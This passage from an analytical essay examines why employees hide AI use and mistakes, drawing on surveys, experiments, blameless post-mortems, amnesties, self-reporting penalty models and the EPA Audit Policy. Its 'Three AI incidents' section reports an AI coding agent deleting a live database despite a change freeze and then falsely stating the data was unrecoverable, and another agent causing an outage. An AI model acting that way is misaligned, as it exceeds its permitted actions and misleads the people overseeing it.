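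Staff would also need to know which AI events to report. HHS OIG interviewed administrators at 34 hospitals for its 2012 report, and none of the hospitals kept a list of events that staff had to report. HHS OIG recommended that federal agencies create one. A list for AI could begin with doses the AI invented, patient details typed into a public chatbot, and AI-written notes that record an examination nobody performed. It should explicitly include mistakes that someone caught in time.

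## Disclosing AI use and AI mistakes at work

To hear about AI mistakes, an employer needs staff who are willing to admit that they used AI. The case for protected reporting assumes that fear of punishment is a main reason they keep quiet. The Melbourne study allows a rough check of that assumption. Among employees who use AI at work, 61% had avoided revealing it, but only 44% had ever broken a policy on it. Even if everyone who broke a policy also hid their AI use, that leaves 17% who hid it without, by their own account, breaking any policy. They are more than a quarter of those who hid it, and a promise not to punish rule-breaking would have given them little reason to speak up.

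### The reasons people give

Workplace software companies have surveyed people about why they hide AI use. About a third of workers kept it secret in a survey by Ivanti, an IT software company, according to Fortune (2025) and EMARKETER's *AI at work*. Security Magazine's *49% of Americans Hide AI Use from Employers* (2025) reported similar research by Laserfiche. Slingshot surveyed 500 people, according to BriefGlance's *45% of Employees Conceal AI Use at Work, Citing Perception Fears*, and BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work* broke the answers down by age. TechRadar's *Intentionally hide using AI* described a 2026 survey in which a third of AI users said they would avoid telling their managers.

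| Possible cause of silence | What respondents said |
|---|---|
| Formal rules | 16% feared seeming to disregard company policy (Security Magazine); about 30% cited restrictive policies or colleagues' reactions (TechRadar) |
| Social penalty | 16% feared seeming lazy (Security Magazine); 27% felt like impostors and didn't want their abilities questioned (EMARKETER); 47% of workers aged 18 to 28 feared judgement (BetaNews) |
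| Job and workload | 30% feared job cuts and 30% feared more work (EMARKETER); 24% cited job security (BriefGlance) |
| Keeping an advantage | 36% liked having a "secret advantage" (EMARKETER) |
| No need to tell | 44% to 57% of workers in the older age groups (BetaNews) |

Each survey offered its own list of answers, so the percentages are comparable only within a survey. Fear of breaking the rules matters, but it doesn't stand out. In Laserfiche's survey it tied with fear of seeming lazy, and the most common reasons in Ivanti's were about gaining an advantage, workload and job security. People may also prefer to give a flattering reason, such as wanting a "secret advantage", than to admit they are afraid of their boss.

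Some employers do formally punish staff over their use of AI. Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reported that Gloucestershire Police had dismissed a member of staff for breaking its AI rules and using personal accounts to get around blocked sites. In an employment tribunal case, a company said it had dismissed a man for relying on AI-written text, but he argued that the real reason was his complaints about how it handled data. OSHA's test would help here too. If colleagues who relied on AI text but had not complained about data handling kept their jobs, the AI rule was probably a pretext.

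In the survey of 25,000 people that Claims Journal covered, 63% worried that their manager might think AI could do their job. Dan Adika, WalkMe's chief executive, told Lichtenberg that employees who teach an AI system what they know make themselves easier to replace. Similarly, an account manager who reports that a chatbot now writes most of her summaries shows her employer that AI can do part of her job. Immunity from discipline doesn't protect her if her employer later decides that the team needs fewer people.

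An employee who reports might also lose the tool. In Microsoft's UK research, 28% of employees said their company provided no approved option, so those who report may have nothing to switch to. Losing the tool can be severe for some staff. Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals for *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* They used generative AI to work more productively and rely less on sighted colleagues, but their employers' policies sometimes prevented them from using it. They were also more vulnerable than sighted colleagues to AI's invented answers, so their employers have a particular interest in hearing about their near misses.

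### When people don't know they should tell

People sometimes don't disclose their AI use because of a misunderstanding. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied freelancers, who negotiate with each client separately. Their work therefore shows how people interpret rules without a company policy. The researchers interviewed 41 freelancers, surveyed another 100, asked 145 clients similar questions, and then showed the clients' AI policies to 100 more freelancers.

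The freelancers' most common practice was to disclose AI use only if the client asked. Nearly two-thirds of them thought clients could usually recognize AI work by looking at it, and one took a client's failure to mention it as "a silent 'yes'". Clients were much less sure, rating their confidence in spotting AI at 3.11 out of 5. A freelancer could therefore assume that a client knew about the AI use and didn't mind, when the client thought no AI was involved.

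Written policies did not clear this up. Many allowed AI for "minor" tasks, but freelancers and clients disagreed about what was minor. Freelancers considered drafting emails minor, for example, while clients thought it depended on the recipient. An employer that asks staff to report "significant" AI use should expect the same confusion.

Freelancers said they would disclose more readily under policies that encouraged AI use, but clients most often demanded disclosure under policies that discouraged or banned AI. If employees behave the same way, employers that ban AI will learn the least about its use, even though they are the most worried about it. However, these were stated intentions, and freelancers have no job security to protect.

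Other people hide AI use because they are proud of their work. For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 professionals, excluding anyone whose employer explicitly prohibited generative AI. Participants saw their ability to remove signs of AI from a text as proof of their expertise. The sample is small, but it shows that people hide AI use even without an explicit ban. Xia and colleagues warn that this habit also stops coworkers from learning from one another. An analyst who has learned to spot market figures invented by a chatbot could teach the rest of the team, but only by admitting to using one.

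### Experiments on the social penalty

Researchers have tested whether people who expect colleagues to think less of them are right. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants. Dolan (2025), in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, gives the details:

- In the first, 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard at work. Those who imagined using AI expected others to find them lazier, less competent and more replaceable, and said they would be less likely to disclose it.
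- In the second, 1,215 people read descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from another source or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent, whatever the employee's age, gender or occupation.
- In the third, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers, and their pay depended on the performance of the candidate they chose. Those who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while frequent users preferred daily users.
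- In the fourth, 1,006 people judged candidates for manual or digital tasks. The penalty disappeared when the task clearly suited AI.

The evaluators didn't know the people they were judging. Reif suggested that the effect might be weaker among colleagues who know each other's work, as office colleagues usually do.

Other experiments suggest that the penalty extends to real work and pay. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had 1,026 engineers review identical code. Reviewers who believed that an engineer had used AI rated that engineer's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Jin Kim and colleagues (2025) found across 11 studies with 3,846 participants that people reduced the pay of workers who used AI. Workers can therefore lose money for using AI even if their employer never disciplines anyone.

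*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) summarizes 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after learning that they had used AI. Softer wording, such as a note that a human had reviewed the output, did not prevent the drop. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so an employer can't solve the problem by making everyone disclose. Staying silent is also risky, because trust fell further if someone else exposed the AI use.

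These results help explain why so many people risk hiding their AI use. Suppose a worker loses *D* in trust by disclosing it and *E* if someone else exposes it, and that the chance of exposure is *q*. A worker who cares only about trust will stay silent if *q* × *E* is less than *D*. With invented numbers, if disclosure loses the worker 18 points of trust and exposure loses them 30, they will stay silent unless the chance of exposure is above 60%. At ICML, hidden phrases caught about one rule-breaker in six, so exposure would have had to reduce trust more than six times as much as disclosure for such a person to disclose. Most employers probably catch a smaller share.

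### Disclosure to managers

In *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies*, Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues (2025) tested disclosure inside a large consulting firm. They hired two junior analysts to write research briefs for pitches to four fictitious clients. The analysts wrote each brief without AI and then revised it with ChatGPT. Of the 92 managers who completed the experiment, 43 knew how the analysts had made each version and 49 didn't.

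The uninformed managers couldn't tell which briefs ChatGPT had contributed to. Seventy-eight percent thought it had contributed to the revised briefs, and 73% thought so of the originals. They still rated the revised briefs 0.39 points higher on a seven-point scale. Among the informed managers, the advantage was about 0.17 points, too small to distinguish from zero in a group of that size. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant either, so it is unclear how much disclosure reduced the advantage.

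The effect on credit for effort was clearer. Informed managers estimated that the AI-assisted versions had taken about a quarter fewer hours than the originals. Those versions had actually taken longer, because the analysts wrote the originals first and then revised them. A manager who underestimates the hours may give the analyst more work or bill the client for less.

Disclosure did benefit the firm by reassuring managers, but the analysts who disclosed lost credit for their work. Among the managers who didn't know the source, those most worried about leaks and false information strongly opposed letting analysts use ChatGPT. Equally worried managers who knew the source showed no significant preference for forbidding it.

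Managers also suspect analysts who avoid AI. Even when the researchers told managers that analysts had written a brief without ChatGPT, 44% still believed the analysts had used it. When people already suspect everyone, they trust staff who say nothing less than they once did, and they don't fully trust staff who honestly deny using AI either.

### A field experiment with nothing to punish

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) most clearly separates social penalty from formal punishment. Almog hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, for $10 each to categorize images. After giving a first answer for each image, workers saw an AI recommendation and could change their answer to match it. An HR specialist would review their results, and 30% of the workers would get an offer to repeat the job at double the rate.

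The specialist saw only the accuracy of each worker's final answers in one randomly chosen group, and in another also saw how often each worker had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see and that the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurately they would do the same AI-assisted job again. Using the AI was part of the job, so workers had no reason to fear discipline for it.

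Workers switched to the AI's answer 30.5% of the time when their reliance was private and 26.2% when it was visible. Their accuracy also fell, from 79.1% to 76.4%. Workers in a third group knew the specialist had heard about their strong track records, but this didn't reduce the effect. Almog then asked workers which quality they wanted their public feedback to emphasize. When the feedback would also show how much they relied on AI, more than twice as many chose confidence in their own judgement.

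Workers were right to worry about how their AI use would look. Almog later paid some of them to evaluate others, and their earnings depended only on the accuracy of the worker they were eventually paired with. They still marked down heavy AI users. On average, accepting three more AI recommendations hurt a candidate's evaluation slightly more than one wrong answer did. The experiment can't separate embarrassment from concern about future income, since the specialist's opinion affected who got more work. But in Almog's companion study, concern about image reduced AI use even when no money was at stake.

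The result gives employers reason to be cautious about monitoring as well as reporting. A dashboard that shows managers how much each person relies on an approved AI tool may lead staff to use it less, do worse work, or switch to a tool the dashboard doesn't cover.

### Whether team norms change the result

In spring 2026, Atlassian, which makes software for teamwork, ran an experiment in which 961 US office workers read the same email summarizing a business proposal, supposedly written by the same colleague. Some also saw a note disclosing AI use. They were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project than those who saw no mention of AI.

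Atlassian also reports that raters found the AI user "10x lazier". If this compares the shares of raters who called the colleague lazy, the ratio could be large mainly because very few raters said so in the comparison group, so the 24-point gap is more informative. Raters were somewhat more likely to recommend the colleague when the note said AI was used to support the team and the client (51%) than when it said AI saved time (43%). Both rates were well below the rate for colleagues who didn't mention AI.

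The penalty for seeming lazy almost vanished among participants who described their workplace as one that celebrates AI use. They even rated AI users as more efficient than colleagues who disclosed nothing. But Atlassian did not assign participants to workplace cultures, so culture may not explain the difference. People in such workplaces probably use AI more, and Reif and colleagues found that frequent users judge other users less harshly. Schilke and Reimann found that favourable attitudes to technology weakened the loss of trust but did not eliminate it. A company that begins celebrating AI can't assume that its sceptics will start to think like the enthusiasts in Atlassian's sample. Testing this would require introducing the change in randomly chosen teams.

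Atlassian's separate survey of 1,006 workers found that nearly 80% were open about their AI use with managers and peers. This and the Melbourne finding that 61% had avoided revealing their use could both be true, because someone may tell colleagues that they use AI without mentioning that it wrote a particular report. The Melbourne fieldwork was also more than a year older, and norms are changing. According to Lichtenberg, 45.2% of US workers admitted in 2025 that they had bluffed about their knowledge of AI at a meeting, and a year later only 28.3% did, which suggests that people in some offices were embarrassed about not using it.

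### How far surveys understate AI use

If people feel ashamed of using AI, they may hide it from researchers too. In *Underreporting of AI Use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) asked 338 University of Chicago undergraduates about their own AI use and that of their peers. About 60% said they used AI, but the figure for peers was 90%. Since the respondents all came from the same student body, the two figures should roughly agree if everyone is honest and well informed.

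One reading is that students understate their own use but feel freer to be truthful about their peers, so their answers about peers are more accurate. Ling and colleagues favour this explanation, partly because of a second survey in which they asked 98 undergraduates to explain the gap. According to The Hechinger Report, respondents said admitting to AI use was like admitting to being lazy or unable to do the work alone. One respondent thought students feared getting caught and possibly expelled.

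The other possible explanation is that students overestimate their peers' use. They hear people talking about ChatGPT and see it open on laptops, and conclude that everyone uses it. Students often make this mistake about heavy drinking and drug use. One respondent thought a small, visible group was creating this impression.

The wording may also matter. The Hechinger Report describes the second figure as the share who believed that "the average student on campus" used AI. A student could correctly believe that 60% of students used AI and still answer yes, because the typical student would then be a user. If respondents understood the question this way, part of the gap can be explained without dishonesty or misjudgement.

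The true figure is therefore probably between 60% and 90%, but the survey alone can't show where in that range. An independent measure would help. At ICML, the classifier pointed to far more forbidden AI use than reviewers admitted in the anonymous survey, which suggests under-reporting. An employer could ask staff both questions and treat the answers as a rough range, with logs as a partial check.

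The first reading also bears on the case for immunity. An anonymous survey gives people almost complete protection from punishment. If many of them still don't tell the truth, a promise not to discipline them won't be enough to make them honest.

### Disclosure without detection in academic publishing

Most academic journals now tell authors to declare their use of AI, but few can detect it reliably. For *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing* (2025), Yongyuan He and Yi Bu examined the policies of 5,114 journals and found that about 70% had an AI policy, usually requiring disclosure. AI-assisted writing grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without. They also searched the full text of roughly 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, or 0.1%, explicitly disclosed AI use.

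Estimates of actual use are far higher. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues (2025) tracked words that suddenly became more common after ChatGPT appeared, and concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024. Their figure covers different papers from He and Bu's, so the two can't be compared precisely. It also includes light polishing, which some publishers don't require authors to declare. But even if only one AI-assisted paper in ten had needed a declaration, the number of declarations would still be more than ten times too low.

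Fear of formal punishment is a weak explanation for why authors didn't disclose AI use, because the policies generally allowed AI-assisted writing as long as authors declared it. But declaring it could count against them with a sceptical reviewer, and they had almost no chance of being found out if they said nothing. Authors also learn to hide signs of AI use. Xia and colleagues cite research showing that "delve" became less common once people associated it with AI text.

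A company that asks staff to add an AI declaration to their reports may get a similar result. If 2% of reports carry one, the company has learned almost nothing about the other 98%. If a form required everyone to state what they used, including "no AI", staff who wanted to hide their AI use would at least have to lie, which some will be reluctant to do.

### Blameless reviews after software failures

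Admitting an AI mistake is harder than admitting AI use, since it means admitting both. Software teams have a well-established way to make errors easier to admit. After a serious failure, many hold a blameless review, also called a blameless post-mortem. John Allspaw, then an executive at the online marketplace Etsy, described the practice in a 2012 essay, *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture*, which drew on Dekker's work.

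The engineers involved can write, without fear of punishment, a detailed account of what they did and when, what they saw, and what they expected and assumed. The group starts from the view that the action made sense to the person at the time, and asks why. If an engineer deleted a live database, the group asks why the live and test systems looked alike, why one command could delete everything and why no alarm went off. The review ends with a list of repairs, each assigned to a person, and the team usually shares the document so that others can learn from it.

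Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) recommends deciding in advance which events require a review, such as any loss of data or a fault that customers notice. Automatic triggers mean that nobody has to volunteer. The main limit is that teams generally already know about these events, so the reviews improve explanations more than they reveal additional failures, much as confidential interviews did in Dekker and Laursen's study. A programmer whose agent deletes the wrong folder can quietly restore it from a backup without triggering a review. To learn of such mistakes, the team would have to treat a reported near miss as grounds for a review and keep the review short enough that reporting doesn't feel like a penalty.

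### Three AI incidents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an AI agent made by the coding company Replit. Although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes, the agent deleted a live database, and its messages wrongly stated that the data could not be restored. Lemkin reported the incident on social media. Replit took responsibility. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, although Lemkin's public complaint left it little choice.

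Amazon's response to a similar case was more ambiguous. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption to a cloud service in December after it deleted and recreated part of the system. Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error, not AI error", saying an engineer had broader access than expected. The company then required a second person to review changes to live systems.

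The remedy is what a blameless review might have recommended, but the public explanation blames the user, even though excessive permissions are usually a failure of the system that grants them. Engineers elsewhere in the company could reasonably conclude that if an agent they supervise causes damage, the company will describe it as their mistake, which gives them a reason to say less about the next incident.

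In the third case, the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to the Australian government in 2025 under a contract worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. Deloitte refunded part of its fee and issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a generative AI tool. The disclosure came only after an outsider had found the errors, and Schilke and Reimann found that this order of events damages trust the most.

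None of these incidents became public through an ordinary internal report. Companies rarely publicize mistakes that staff report early and fix, so these cases are poor evidence of whether internal reporting works. They are better evidence of how companies respond. In all three, the useful changes were to access, review or disclosure, and publicly blaming a user added nothing to them.

### Amnesties for unapproved tools

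An employer could also declare an amnesty, a fixed period in which staff can name the unapproved AI tools they use without facing discipline. This fits the evidence on unclear rules, since people who broke a rule unknowingly could come forward without having to prove that they didn't know about it. None of the experiments on disclosure tested an amnesty, but their results suggest that the response would be modest. Staff who came forward would still face doubts about their competence, worry about job cuts and risk losing the tool.

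An employer can address some of the reasons staff don't disclose their AI tools. It could ask teams, rather than individuals, to list their tools, so that no one person stands out. Staff could send the list to someone who doesn't write their performance reviews. The employer could also promise not to block a tool until it has offered a replacement that does the same job. If the first team to come forward loses its summarizing tool the following week, other teams will probably leave theirs off the list.

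As with incident reports, the company would need an independent count to tell whether the amnesty worked. Claims Journal cites the security firm Cyberhaven, which tracks data movements and found that a third of employees used AI through personal accounts. If a company's own logs showed 1,000 people doing this and 300 declared it during the amnesty, at least 700 had stayed silent. Checking the logs again six months later would show whether people had moved to the approved tool, although both checks would miss AI use on phones. The company should compare only totals, because matching names to find out who had not declared their use would give staff good reason to distrust the next amnesty.

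## Reduced penalties for those who report themselves

An amnesty weakens deterrence only a little because it is temporary. If an employer offered the same terms all year, staff could use any forbidden tool, report it and lose nothing. The employer could instead keep the ban, penalize the people it catches, and give a smaller penalty to anyone who reports themselves before being caught. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modeled how much smaller that penalty must be to bring every rule-breaker forward without weakening deterrence.

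### How a discount can preserve deterrence

Suppose an employer catches 10% of the people who use a forbidden chatbot, and the penalty costs each of them 100, in whatever units they value their time and career. The argument takes four steps:

1. A worker who uses the chatbot and says nothing has a 10% chance of losing 100, an expected loss of 10. Workers who gain more than 10 from the chatbot use it, and the others don't.
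2. The employer announces that anyone who reports before it catches them will receive a penalty of 9.9 instead.
3. Everyone who uses the chatbot now does better by reporting, because 9.9 is less than 10.
4. Using the chatbot costs 9.9 where it used to cost 10, so almost exactly the same people use it as before.

In general, if the employer catches people with probability *p* and gives them a penalty *S*, it should set the penalty for self-reporters, *r*, just below *p* × *S*. If *p* is 0.1, the employer then learns about all of the use instead of a tenth of it.

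Enforcement also costs less. In a company of 1,000 people, 300 of whom use the chatbot, auditing a random 10% of staff takes 100 audits and catches about 30 users. With the discount, the 300 report themselves, and the employer needs to audit only 10% of the other 700, which takes 70 audits. The employer also never has to impose the full penalty, which is a real saving if that penalty is dismissal. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that employers already use this logic when they treat staff who admit to drug use or petty theft more favourably than those they catch.

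The company still needs the 70 audits even though in theory they find nobody, because without them *p* would fall to zero and nobody would have a reason to report. *Creating incentives for industry self-policing* (2000), a discussion paper on US environmental policy, similarly concludes that self-policing reduces inspection costs but can't eliminate them, because the deterrent has to stay credible.

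Kaplow and Shavell's basic result depends on the strong assumptions that people know *p* and *S* and compare expected losses, audits never make mistakes, the authority keeps its word, and reporting has no downside apart from the penalty. Kaplow and Shavell relaxed some of these. People who dislike risk would accept a sure loss of somewhat more than 10 to avoid a 10% chance of losing 100, so the discount works even better for them. If audits wrongly clear a guilty person a fifth of the time, the employer has to lower *r* from about 10 to about 8. Because processing reports also costs money, self-reporting with *p* at 10% saves on enforcement only if an audit costs more than nine times as much as processing a report, although an employer that wants the information may be willing to pay extra for it.

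Offences also differ in seriousness, so people may confess only to a lesser one. A worker who has pasted client contracts into a chatbot could admit only to drafting emails with it, accept the smaller penalty and hope that nobody looks further. Kaplow and Shavell's solution is to audit people who admit to lesser offences less often than people who admit to nothing, and to exempt only those who admit to the worst offence. An employer would have to do this through its ordinary random audits, because searches triggered by reports would discourage reporting, as the retail chain's drug tests probably did.

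The discount should also shrink as evidence accumulates. Suppose the full penalty is 100. If a live database disappears and nobody knows why, the engineer responsible might face a 10% chance of discovery, and a penalty of 9.9 for confessing would be low enough to bring the engineer forward. Once the logs point to one team and the chance rises to 80%, any penalty below 80 would be low enough. Kaplow and Shavell therefore recommend a large reduction for people who confess while investigators have little evidence and a small one for people who wait.

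### When colleagues' opinions count

The experiments on disclosure showed that people who admit to using AI lose standing even when nobody disciplines them. Reporting may also bring a benefit, such as getting the tool approved. To include both, let *c* be the social cost of others knowing about the AI use, and let *b* be the benefit of reporting. (Earlier, *b* stood for the gain from using the tool.) A worker who reports loses *r* and *c* for certain and gains *b*. A worker who stays silent loses *S* and *c*, but only if caught. The worker therefore reports when

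*r* + *c* − *b* < *p* × (*S* + *c*)

If *S* = 100, *p* = 0.1, *c* = 15 and *b* = 0, a worker who stays silent expects to lose 0.1 × 115, or 11.5. A worker who reports loses at least 15, even if the employer waives the penalty completely, so the worker stays silent. To make reporting the better choice under a full waiver, the employer would have to raise the chance of detection above about 13% (15 divided by 115) or offer a benefit worth more than 3.5.

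It could also reduce *c* for people who report. If only one person on the security team knows who reported, the social cost might be 1 instead of 15, while people caught in an audit would still lose 15. Someone who reports would then lose *r* + 1, compared with 11.5 for staying silent, so the employer could impose any penalty below 10.5 and still receive the report. In this example, confidentiality makes reporting the better choice, while immunity alone does not. The penalty would have to be something colleagues don't notice, such as a short training course.

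Under the same formula, someone with no social cost to fear (*c* = 0) will always report when *r* = 0. But their expected cost of using the tool falls from 10 to 0, so the ban no longer deters them. Someone with a social cost of 15 stays silent, and the ban deters them as much as before. Immunity without confidentiality therefore reduces deterrence among people who don't mind others knowing, without getting any reports from people who do.

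Employers can easily overestimate *b*. When a company approves a tool, everyone who wanted it benefits, including those who kept quiet, so a worker may prefer to wait for a colleague to come forward. The prospect of approval gives workers a reason to report only if their own report makes approval more likely. An employer should also treat people who ask before using a tool at least as well as people who confess afterwards, or breaking the rule will become the quickest way to get approval. But staff can then ask for a tool without admitting that they already use it. The employer would learn which tools staff want, but not which data they have already exposed.

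### Use, incidents and near misses

AI use, harmful incidents and near misses differ greatly in how likely they are to be discovered without a self-report, and often only one person knows about a near miss. For incidents, discovery here means that someone connects the harm to a particular person's AI use. The table uses invented probabilities, with *S* = 100 and *c* = 15 throughout.

| | Chance of discovery | Expected cost of silence | Penalty at which a worker still reports | Benefit needed if the penalty is zero |
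|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a forbidden tool | 10% | 11.5 | None | More than 3.5 |
| Harmful incident | 50% | 57.5 | Anything below 42.5 | None |
| Near miss | 1% | 1.15 | None | More than 13.85 |

An employer can keep a substantial penalty for incidents that are likely to come out anyway and still receive reports of them. This helps because clients most want someone to answer for the harm after an incident.

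Threats are almost useless for getting staff to report near misses. Even if the employer raised the penalty tenfold, to 1,000, the expected loss from staying silent would be only 10.15, still less than the social loss from reporting. Confidentiality would help more, since it would reduce the social loss to 1, slightly below the 1.15 expected from silence at the current penalty, but the trouble of filling in a form could easily make silence the better choice again. Staff who report near misses therefore need both protection and a benefit, such as a repair they can see. Immunity would weaken deterrence very little here, because a 1% chance of losing 100 was deterring hardly anyone. The immunity has to cover the forbidden use as well as the mistake.

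Aviation's waiver probably benefits from a higher chance of detection, *p*, than most employers can achieve. A pilot who leaves the assigned altitude knows that the FAA may have seen it on radar, so protection from a penalty is worth having. An analyst who deletes an AI-invented figure before anyone reads the report has much less to fear and so less use for immunity.

### What US firms did when offered a discount

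The closest field test comes from US environmental law. In the early 1990s, some firms that found pollution violations in their own operations and reported them received large fines for problems that regulators might never have detected. After companies complained, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced its Audit Policy in 1995. According to EPA, a firm qualifies for the full reduction if it meets nine conditions:

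- It found the violation through an environmental audit or a system for managing compliance.
- The law did not already require the monitoring that revealed it.
- It told EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery.
- It did so before a regulator would probably have found out anyway.
- It corrected the violation, in most cases within 60 days.
- It takes steps to prevent a recurrence.
- It had no closely related violation at the same site in the past three years, and the violation is not part of a pattern across its sites in the past five.
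- The violation caused no serious harm, created no imminent and substantial danger, and broke no existing order or agreement.
- It cooperates with EPA.

An environmental fine has one part based on how serious the violation was and a second that recovers the money the firm saved by not complying. A firm that meets all nine conditions avoids all of the first part, and a firm that meets all except systematic discovery avoids 75% of it. EPA can still collect the second part in both cases.

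EPA's discount, unlike Kaplow and Shavell's, therefore doesn't depend on the chance of detection. Suppose a firm saved 50 by not installing a filter, and the seriousness of the violation adds another 50 to the fine. If EPA waives the second 50 for firms that report but still recovers the savings, the firm pays 50 if it reports. If it stays silent, it pays on average 100 multiplied by the chance of detection, so it pays less by reporting only if that chance is above 50%. A firm that forgot to file a form has saved almost nothing, so it pays less by reporting even if detection is unlikely. We would therefore expect firms to report mostly paperwork violations.

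Violations that firms reported to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under its Audit Policy seem to have been less severe than those the agency found itself. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared about 3,400 violations from 137 Audit Policy cases with those that EPA found through ordinary enforcement between 1994 and 1999. Reporting and record-keeping made up 91.5% of the self-reported violations, but only 17.0% of the others. Since a missing report can be serious if it conceals dangerous chemicals, they also compared the fines before any discount, which again suggested that the self-reported violations were less severe. One EPA newsletter highlighted 600 violations, 511 of which concerned the telephone company GTE's failure to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

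The policy excludes serious harm, which explains some of this gap, and EPA's inspectors presumably look for serious violations first. Even so, an employer should look at what its staff report as well as how much. It could receive five hundred reports of grammar checkers and still not know whether staff were putting client data into AI tools.

The paperwork pattern seems to have lasted. Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018) reports that disclosures rose by 75%, to about 545 a year, after EPA opened an online portal in 2015, and that more than half involved the emergency planning law, which requires firms to tell authorities about hazardous chemicals. The portal may have helped by making reporting easier, but EPA's before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

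### Inspections and what happened after disclosure

In *Turning Themselves In*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, or if EPA had singled them out for closer scrutiny. This fits the model, in which a discount is worth more to someone who expects an inspection. Other research on the policy found no sign that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure, so the link is plausible but not settled. Short and Toffel also found some evidence that state laws granting immunity encouraged disclosure, but none that laws keeping audit documents out of court did.

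Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, then studied how facilities performed after reporting their own violations. They compared 688 that had done so with about 19,300 that had not, matching each discloser with facilities in the same industry that had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement in each of the previous two years. They measured performance by abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank, among the facilities that had to report them.

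After disclosure, abnormal releases fell by 20% relative to the comparison group, or about 0.35 fewer a year from an average of 1.7. Inspections fell by 17%. Both effects appeared only at facilities with clean records over the previous two years, where releases and inspections each fell by 23%. Among facilities with recent violations, those that disclosed did no better than those that didn't, and regulators inspected the disclosing facilities as often as before. In the 2011 published version, Toffel and Short again reported that regulators shifted enforcement away from firms that disclosed and that those firms' performance improved.

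This is encouraging evidence that a discount doesn't simply let offenders off. But matching can't account for everything, such as a firm hiring a better environmental manager, which may lead it both to disclose an old violation and to have fewer spills. Firms also report their own releases, so the measure isn't fully independent. The difference between firms with good and poor records is less certain for releases than for inspections, because for releases it fell just short of conventional statistical significance.

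The model probably also fits firms better than it fits workers, because firms have lawyers who can estimate the chance of an inspection, and no single person bears all the embarrassment. But a firm may not know that it is breaking the law until it investigates, and the investigation creates documents that a regulator can find. Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed in earlier work that regulators lower the fine the more they relied on the firm's own audit to detect the violation. A department head who asks the team to list its AI tools faces a similar problem, so the employer could promise not to use the list as evidence against the team.

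EPA still uses the Audit Policy, but its approach to enforcement has changed. *Client Notice EPA Memorandum* (Fish and Walkley, 2026) describes a December 2025 memo that told EPA's enforcement staff to put compliance ahead of prolonged negotiation or aggressive enforcement. *How EPA's Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses*, a guide from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that the new approach still emphasizes the policy. If firms conclude that fines have become less likely, the model predicts fewer disclosures even as EPA encourages them. An employer that launches a reporting scheme while cutting its audit budget should also expect fewer disclosures.

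### People who misjudge the risk

Kaplow and Shavell acknowledged that many people don't report and gave three possible reasons: the discount may be too small, people may underestimate the chance or size of the penalty, and some may know they are unlikely to be caught. In the opening example, workers who think the chance of detection is 5% expect to lose 5 by staying silent, so none of them would accept an offer of 9.9.

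Publishing the number of audits and what they found would correct this only if the risk of detection is higher than staff believe. If staff overestimate the risk, publication would reduce reporting, and the employer would have to improve detection before publicizing it.

People who correctly believe they are unlikely to be caught are harder to persuade to report. Suppose half the chatbot users work on office computers, where the chance of detection is 20%, and half on their own phones, where it is 1%. The average is 10.5%, so the employer sets *r* at 9.9. Everyone on an office computer reports, because the expected penalty for staying silent is 20, but nobody on a phone does, because theirs is only 1. To get reports from both groups, the employer would have to set *r* below 1, which would cut the deterrent for office users from 20 to less than 1. A discount based on average risk therefore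 mostly reveals use that the employer had a fair chance of finding anyway.

The arithmetic favours a lower penalty for tool use that the employer could make safe with a better product, because weaker deterrence does little harm there. It favours a higher penalty for pasting customer data into public chatbots, even though some staff who use chatbots on their phones will not report themselves.

### Promises that staff don't believe

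A worker who is offered immunity for self-reporting may doubt the employer's promise and fear the full penalty. If reporting brings no social harm and no other benefit, the worker will report only if the employer seems less likely to break its promise than to find out on its own. If detection is 10% likely, a worker who sees an 11% chance of a broken promise will stay silent. For a near miss with a 1% chance of discovery, the worker would have to be more than 99% sure that the employer will keep its promise. The size of the penalty doesn't affect the decision, because it is the same whether the worker is caught or reports and is punished anyway.

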